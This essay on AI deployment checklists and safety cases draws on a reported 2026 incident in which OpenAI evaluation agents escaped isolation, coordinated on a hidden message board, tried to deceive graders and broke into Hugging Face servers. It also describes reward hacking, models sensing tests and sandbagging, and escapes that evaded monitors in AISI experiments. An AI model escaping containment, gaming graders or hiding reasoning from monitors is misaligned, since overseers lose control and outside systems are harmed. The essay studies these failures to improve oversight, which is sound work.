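In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark scored them.

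They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The immediate consequences were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Because the incident was a warning of a severe risk, it is a useful case for asking what a checklist could have caught.

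That list could not be a release checklist, because most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Legal duties can also leave out unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's rules on reporting serious incidents apply once a company puts a model on the market.

An item about dangerous capabilities would not have been enough either, because the agents escaped during the capability evaluation itself. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that giving the models the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level. An evaluator who had examined only that configuration might have concluded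 that the models posed little risk.

The best candidate is a check on whether agents in the test environment can reach the internet or one another. By late May, an internal team had seen agents do both. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant.

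In May and June, another checklist item would have added little to what OpenAI's staff had already seen. They had a bad answer, but it did not change the decision, and in the earlier calculation a check that doesn't change the decision has no value. The item might have helped if it had required staff to take the answer to someone with the authority and the duty to stop the work.

On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, after three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on July 6. If the checklist item had been "Have we closed the known route?", the answer would have been reassuring. But on July 8 the agents reached the internet again, through a flaw nobody had known about. A better item would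 have been "Has a highly capable model tried to escape by any route and failed?", though a failed attempt would not have proved that the next one would fail too.

A more routine checklist item, checking that each task can be solved, might also have helped. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task properly kept working and looked for other ways to get a passing score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar case in a cybersecurity evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and it set off a security alert but did no damage.

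Few people would have put "Can every task be solved?" on a list of critical items before these incidents, because it sounds like a question about the quality of a benchmark. This casts doubt on the premise that designers can identify the important items beforehand. The question is also hard to answer, because proving that no solution exists can be harder than finding one. It may be better to use the finding to tell agents that they can report a task as impossible, or to end an attempt sooner.

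OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. Detection alone is also not enough, since a different tool had already raised an alert in June.

The change in what happens after an alert may therefore matter more. Under the new procedure for the most severe alerts, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to a stop rule, a result fixed in advance that blocks or delays a deployment, but it stops a test instead. Staff now need a reason to continue after such an alert, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff still make the decision,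 but OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and resumed most of its work only after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered their design. So a bad answer about isolation can change a decision, although in this case only after the agents had acted.

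These incidents also show that the fourth test needs care. OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Removing every overlapping item would remove one of these protections. Two checks that each catch 70% of faults catch 91% between them if they fail independently, but their failures may be linked. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If one break-in can disable both checks, the second adds much less than the 91% figure suggests.

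### Satisfying the list without being safe

A short, fixed list is easier to satisfy than a long or changing one. If a developer knows the six evaluations that decide a release, it can keep adjusting the model until the model passes all six. Even honest staff can cause this problem by fixing each failure they see. After enough rounds, the model may do well on those evaluations while the dangers they represent remain as great as before.

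OpenAI's report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training without seeing the original program. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward for success, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. A release evaluation can likewise stop measuring what it was meant to measure if the developer rewards a passing result without checking how the model got it.

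The best approach is to ask the same question at every release but change the evaluation. To check whether the safeguards hold, a company can have outsiders invent new attacks each time or keep some attacks secret until the end. This makes it harder to prepare for the evaluation without improving the safeguards. It also makes results harder to compare between models, and new tasks may have undiscovered faults, such as being impossible. A longer fixed list would also be harder to satisfy, but staff may complete more of it as a formality.

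New evaluations also don't solve the problem that an AI model may behave differently when it detects one. Surgical teams don't have this problem, because counting sponges doesn't change how many are on the tray. Models now often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes in one evaluation before release, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

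Collman and colleagues worry that a highly capable model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation of its dangerous abilities. They think this is most likely after a large jump in ability, when developers would most need an accurate result. A model can consider whether it is being tested without cheating in this way.

Nobody has a complete solution to the problem of models behaving differently when they suspect a test. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, and a company can release a model to a few users and watch what it does. Evaluators can also give success and failure different weight. A model that carries out a dangerous task has the ability to do it, even if it suspected a test, but a model that fails may be either unable to do the task or holding back. Success can therefore still be a good reason to stop a release, even when failure is no longer a good reason to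 approve one.

### How an item loses value

An item can also lose value while its wording stays the same. Developers increasingly rely on automated monitors, often other AI models, to catch a misbehaving agent, so a natural item for a deployment review is whether the monitor would catch the agent in time. The monitor may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning (its "chain of thought") or both.

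*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that reading a model's reasoning was promising but might not stay reliable. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The evidence comes from AISI's own testing of models before release (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

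One property is the need to write reasoning down. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. A monitor that checks only written reasoning can't detect reasoning that the model no longer has to write down. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

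In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals. Mythos refused in 64% of its episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and told it to escape, so the result doesn't show how often the released model would try.

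Monitoring remains useful. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI thinks monitoring works best when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. In the July incident, OpenAI found that its agents were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. Their visible actions were less reliable evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

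Suppose the monitoring check in a deployment review used to detect 70% of defects and now detects 35%. In the earlier example, its value would fall from 13.7 units to 6.7, and the chance that a defect remained after a clean result would rise from about 0.6% to 1.4%. The form would look the same, and clean results would become slightly more common because the check would miss more defects.

As one check weakens, the others become more important. In the table, a check was worth only 1.1 units when another had already led staff to fix 90% of the defects. If that other check catches only 45%, the first is worth about 7.4 units. A company that dropped its isolation check because monitoring seemed good enough would have to reconsider if monitoring weakened, even though the isolation hadn't changed.

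## Designing a deployment review that keeps attention on severe risk

A check can lose value while its wording stays the same, so a company can't write one good list and use it for years. It needs a place to keep all the evidence, a way to point evaluators to the few items that matter now, and a written explanation of why those items are enough.

One workable review has three parts. The first is a full record of the tests, settings, incidents and decisions behind a model. Software checks as much of this record as possible, for example by confirming that every test has an up-to-date result. The second is a card of about eight critical items, which people go through together at pause points. The third is a safety case, which explains why the evidence is good enough for the decision.

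Nobody seems to have tested this combination. The software checks have the most direct support, since trauma leaders and surgical nurses often ticked tasks that nobody had done, and a program that compares ticks with logs would catch some of those errors. The case for the card rests on an analogy with surgery, where short lists introduced with training probably reduce complications. Safety cases have long been used in nuclear power and aviation, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

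### How a safety case works

Companies in industries such as energy and transport used to show that a design was safe by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies no reason to think about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread in response. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. According to Buhl and colleagues, reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise.

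Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and add "defeaters", which are doubts about any part of it. The two were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Here is a small invented example:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For three months after release, ordinary users will not get step-by-step help with making a dangerous pathogen from this model. |
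| Argument | A filter blocks such requests, and staff suspend anyone who keeps trying before that person can learn much. |
| Evidence | Twenty testers spent 30 hours each trying to get past the filter, and all failed. In a drill, staff suspended the account within two hours. |
| Challenge | Real attackers may have months. They may also split the work among many accounts. |

The company has to refute each challenge, narrow the claim or openly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping refuted challenges in the document so later reviewers can see that somebody has already considered them.

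The failure of all 20 testers in the example is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks. If every tester had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The result might also have been likely with a weak filter. Suppose a sound filter would stop all 20 testers 95% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be only 61% confident that the filter is sound.

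Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a company has measured (20 testers failed) from what it needs to know (attackers will fail). They think AI evaluation lacks theories for inferring the second from the first, and that methods such as hiring people to attack a model's safeguards give very low confidence.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a more ambitious case, in which a developer argues that its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer's reason is that the model lacks the necessary abilities, even after allowing for a year of better tools and prompting. No practical number of tests could directly confirm so small a probability, so the case depends almost entirely on the developer's reasoning. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient.

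### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had been judged safe in a recent safety case, but fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and later summarised its findings for the nuclear industry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He says that the military had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who operated or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks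 had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The Review blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this assumption made writing the safety case "essentially a paperwork" and box-ticking exercise. The hospital staff who ticked off the resuscitation trolley had made the same assumption. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Such conclusions are easier to reach after an accident, but an engineer should notice fuel beside a 400-degree pipe.

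Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were very long, sometimes to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but paid little attention to whether the argument was right. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same some years earlier. A former railway inspector, for example, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and didn't check what was happening on the ground.

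Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended shorter ones, written in-house with the people who use the equipment, and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence and others later rejected risk cases. We can't use the Nimrod inquiry to estimate how often safety cases fail, because inquiries like it are held only after accidents.

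### Does an argument prevent box-ticking?

A written argument makes unjustified box-ticking harder to hide, because anyone who reads it can dispute weak reasoning, whereas a false tick looks just like a true one. In the pathogen example, an outsider could point out that 20 testers are too few even if the company had not noticed.

But people can also treat a safety case as a box to tick. A reviewer may check only that the case exists, even if its author copied the last model's case and changed the numbers. Haddon-Cave recommends a list of traps by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who warned about cases that make excuses for a known fault and about elaborate diagrams that dazzle their readers. Kelly also observed that organisations often have people who can build a case but nobody skilled at finding its flaws.

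Some of these problems have already appeared in AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. They also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the case for it. An AI company that argues "we tested the model and found nothing" relies entirely on its tests, which is unwise if the model can tell when it is being tested.

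A safety case for an AI model should defend the thresholds in the company's framework, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, as well as show that the company followed its own rules. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute failures of modern aircraft systems to requirements that overlooked a hazard, and none to software that failed to meet its requirements. They give the example of the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

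Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards, and they recommend guarding against both with counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case can become a formality too if its author knows that the launch will go ahead anyway, so the review needs a rule for when a counter-case stops the launch.

### Using AI to complete or read long lists

An AI model can read a huge record in minutes and answer every checklist item in fluent prose, even if nobody did the checks. Companies will want to use models for long checklists, so it matters how well models handle them.

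When models are given many instructions at once, they drop some. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but followed only 60%, 43% and 20% of instructions when given twenty. No error message appeared when a model dropped one. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models almost never followed all 80 rules.

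Part of that fall occurs because one broken rule spoils the whole essay, just as one lapse makes a long care bundle look bad. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each of 80 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, about 60% of its essays would still have been perfect. The extra rules also made it less reliable on each rule, perhaps because it is hard to fit so many required words into a short essay. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models working on another task most often missed instructions that applied at the end of an answer, much as flight crews are least likely to complete the last items on a checklist. A prominent reminder raised compliance to between 90% and 100%, but became unreliable when there were several instructions.

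Judging a document against a list is a different task, and length seems to matter less there. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to grade security reports, some with planted flaws. Putting a check on a longer list (12 checks at most) changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the grader's answers to that check, hardly more than rerunning the same list did (up to 3.2%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reached the same main conclusions whether AI judges read a whole list at once or one item at a time. Neither study shows how an AI reader would manage 300 items.

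A bigger danger is that an AI reader will accept a fluent answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions. An AI judge put the success rate at 65.7%, but a program that checked the answers put it at 21.3%. The models in that experiment are now old, but a company still shouldn't use a language model to judge something a program can check.

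Having a second model judge the same case may add little. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that one AI judge was most confident about. Judges from other companies gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated the errors too.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four models as reviewers of safety cases and similar documents and concluded that they could not yet replace human reviewers. Newer models are far more capable, so that conclusion may no longer hold, but the evidence of shared errors is recent.

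A company could use AI to search the record, quote the relevant passage and give its location. An answer would count as complete only after a program or a person had checked the log or test result it linked to. People would still decide the items on the card.

### An illustrative card

The card below has eight items at three pause points. Its time limits and job titles are only examples, and nobody has tested it.

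| Item | Owner | Evidence required | Stop rule | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before large-scale internal use** | | | | |
| 1. Have capable agents tried to break out of this test environment and failed? | Head of security | Logs of the attempts | Any unapproved connection stops the work until staff fix the cause and try again | After 30 days, or when the model or environment changes |
| 2. Does a severe alert reach someone who can stop the work? | Incident lead | Record of an unannounced drill | If nobody pauses the work within 30 minutes, no large runs until a drill succeeds | After 3 months |
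| **Before release** | | | | |
| 3. Did evaluators test the version and safeguards that users will get? | Release engineer | Software comparison of the two | Any unexplained difference delays release | When either changes |
| 4. Could the model have reached a danger threshold for which safeguards aren't ready? | Head of evaluations | Results, and what testers did to draw out its abilities | "Yes" or "can't tell" blocks release | After 6 months, or when better tools appear |
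| 5. Do the safeguards withstand attacks that the developers haven't seen? | Lead outside tester | Full logs of new attacks | One repeatable attack that gives serious help with severe harm blocks release | After 3 months |
| 6. What is the best argument that this release is unsafe? | A critic outside the launch team | A two-page counter-case, with replies | An unanswered objection about severe harm delays release | At the next release |
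| **After release** | | | | |
| 7. Does monitoring catch as much planted misuse as the safety case assumes? | Head of monitoring | This month's detection rate | A lower rate means tighter access | After 1 month |
| 8. Has anything contradicted an assumption in the safety case? | Author of the safety case | Incidents and changes since the last review | Restrict the affected use until the author revises the case | After 1 month |

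A team could confirm most of these items in a minute or two because the work behind them happens earlier. Item 5 might take outside testers three weeks. Suppose that on the last day they find an attack that works once in every 40 attempts. An attacker can try 40 times in an afternoon, though the launch manager may say that 1 in 40 is rare. The company delays the release because it chose the rule before anybody had a launch date to protect.

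Some exceptions are reasonable. WHO's advice on missing oximeters makes an exception for emergencies, and an AI company might need to release a model urgently to defend against an attack in progress. Someone above the launch team should have to sign the exception and give a reason.

The review also needs to have few stop rules. If each of the four rules before release wrongly stopped 5% of safe models, independently of the others, the company would delay about 19% of its safe releases. With 40 such rules it would delay 87% of them, and managers would soon get used to signing exceptions.

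The expiry dates follow a proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Software can mark an expired item as unanswered. The last two items are of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't restrict a copy on someone else's computer. Such a model needs stricter rules before release.

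### Why each item has one owner

When people share responsibility for a check, each may assume that somebody else will do it. Recent evidence comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in a team with one manager and eight coders.

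With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. With two less capable models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. Agents in teams checked the finished system less often, and when they did see a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's job.

The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write a document on the safety requirements. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

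This result may not transfer to people. The agents in each team were copies of one model, trained to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to take charge of safety would probably do so. Human safety leads can be overruled or worn down, or may want to keep the launch manager happy, and some, like the Tunisian nurses, have no real authority. The experiment also tested which of two known goals a team would favour, but evaluators often have to find faults nobody knows about.

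Still, Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, and OpenAI's staff did not stop the evaluation after the June alert. Naming an owner takes little effort, but giving that person the power to stop the work probably matters more than the title.

### Keeping the card short and useful

Checklists grow because people think of a new item after every incident. Anyone who proposes one should name the item it would replace, or explain why it is worth the attention it would take from the others. The company should also estimate how often the new item would stop a safe release.

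Asgari and colleagues show that adding checks can make a grader reject many more good answers, but doesn't always. When they expanded a hand-written list from two checks to six, the grader caught 100% of flawed reports instead of 52% and still passed 96% of the good ones. On another task, when they went from three general checks to ten, the share of bad answers the grader caught rose only from 92.5% to 95%, while the share of good answers it passed fell from 77.5% to 41%.

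A company should consider retiring a checklist item that never changes a decision, but the item may cover a danger that rarely occurs. Before removing an item that has changed nothing in, say, four reviews, staff should plant the fault it is meant to catch. If another item reliably catches the fault, the first can move to the full record. If nobody catches it, the check needs repair. Staff should retire one item at a time and test again, because when two items catch the same fault, each looks unnecessary and the company could mistakenly remove both.

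AI is a poor choice for pruning the list without supervision. Asgari and colleagues had models revise their checks over several rounds. Of the 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had wrongly failed a good report. One model also deleted as "vague" a question about whether the report left out any other real weakness. The grader caught every unexpected omission with that question but only 8% to 25% without it. A model could easily delete item 6 on the card for the same reason.

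A company should also watch some of its reviews, in person or on video, because the Copenhagen recordings showed much that the forms did not. The observer can note whether the owner was there, whether anyone opened the evidence, and whether the team discussed doubtful answers or hurried past them.

A company can test whether its review works by planting faults in the file. Someone outside the team might insert an old safeguard version or swap the results of two tests, and keep a sealed list of the faults so that none affects a real release. A precise estimate requires many faults. If reviewers catch seven out of ten, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A company with only a few releases a year could also plant faults in practice reviews of old files.

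Some of the practice files should have no faults, because reviewers who objected to everything would appear accurate if every file had a fault. One of the AI-written lists that Asgari and colleagues tested failed 94% of good reports, but it would be 89% accurate on a set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed.

Training also has to continue, because checklist use in the Indian facilities fell after the coaches left. It is better to schedule sessions when the detection rate falls than at fixed intervals.

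### Outside auditors

A company's staff know the system best, can see everything and can fix a problem the same day, but they work for a company that wants to release its model. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should not be "checking their own homework", and that outsiders with access to confidential information should verify their safety claims. These audits would cover internal use as well as public products.

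One proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first matches the best current practice and is recommended for frontier AI in general. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them, and is recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

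Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases brought back in-house after outsiders wrote the one for the Nimrod. A company can do this and still use outsiders, by having its own engineers write the safety case and asking outsiders to challenge it. An auditor who had read the Nimrod case critically could have asked why 40% of the risks were still open.

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and researchers to explore other ways to pay auditors. They also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To avoid the paper-chasing that Lord Cullen heard about, auditors could repeat some of the tests themselves and plant a few faults.

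Brundage and colleagues draw on other industries to argue for outside audits, but they don't measure whether outsiders find more faults in AI models than staff do. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, which gives them expertise but also an interest in the outcome. For the most severe risks, it still seems sensible to require at least one judgement from someone who gains nothing from the launch.

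### An experiment on checklist length

Researchers could test directly whether a long list distracts people who review AI models. They might recruit 174 experienced evaluators and security testers and give them all the same 200-page file on a fictional model, with test results, logs and incident notes. Each reviewer would have six hours to recommend release or delay. The researchers would randomly assign them to three groups of 58:

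- The first group gets a card with eight items.
- The second gets a list of 60 items in random order, including the same eight.
- The third gets the card, along with the results of a program that has already gone through the other 52 items.

The file would have ten planted faults. Reviewers could find five by doing the eight core items properly and three more through the other 52 items. No item would point to the last two. If reviewers with the longer list found fewer of the five core faults than those with the shorter list, the extra items would have drawn attention away from the core ones. If they found as many core faults, plus the three covered by the extra items, the longer list would be better. The last two faults would test whether either list stops reviewers from noticing problems that aren't on it.

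Every reviewer would also get a second file, with no planted faults and about a different fictional model, so the researchers could measure false alarms. Half the reviewers would see this file first. Software would record which pages reviewers opened, so the researchers could count how often someone ticked an item without opening its evidence.

Groups of 58 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of core faults found from 70% to 55%, assuming a modest correlation (0.2) between one reviewer's results on different faults. Paying the reviewers $1,000 a day for two days would cost about $350,000. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used more than that in computing credits.

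People might be more careful than usual in a study, and they would have no launch manager waiting for an answer. Ten faults in one file is also far more than a real reviewer would expect, and the results could depend on which faults the researchers chose. Using several files with different faults would help make the results less dependent on that choice. The researchers could also bring the same people back six months later, when fewer would be expecting a fault, and give them a new file containing only one.
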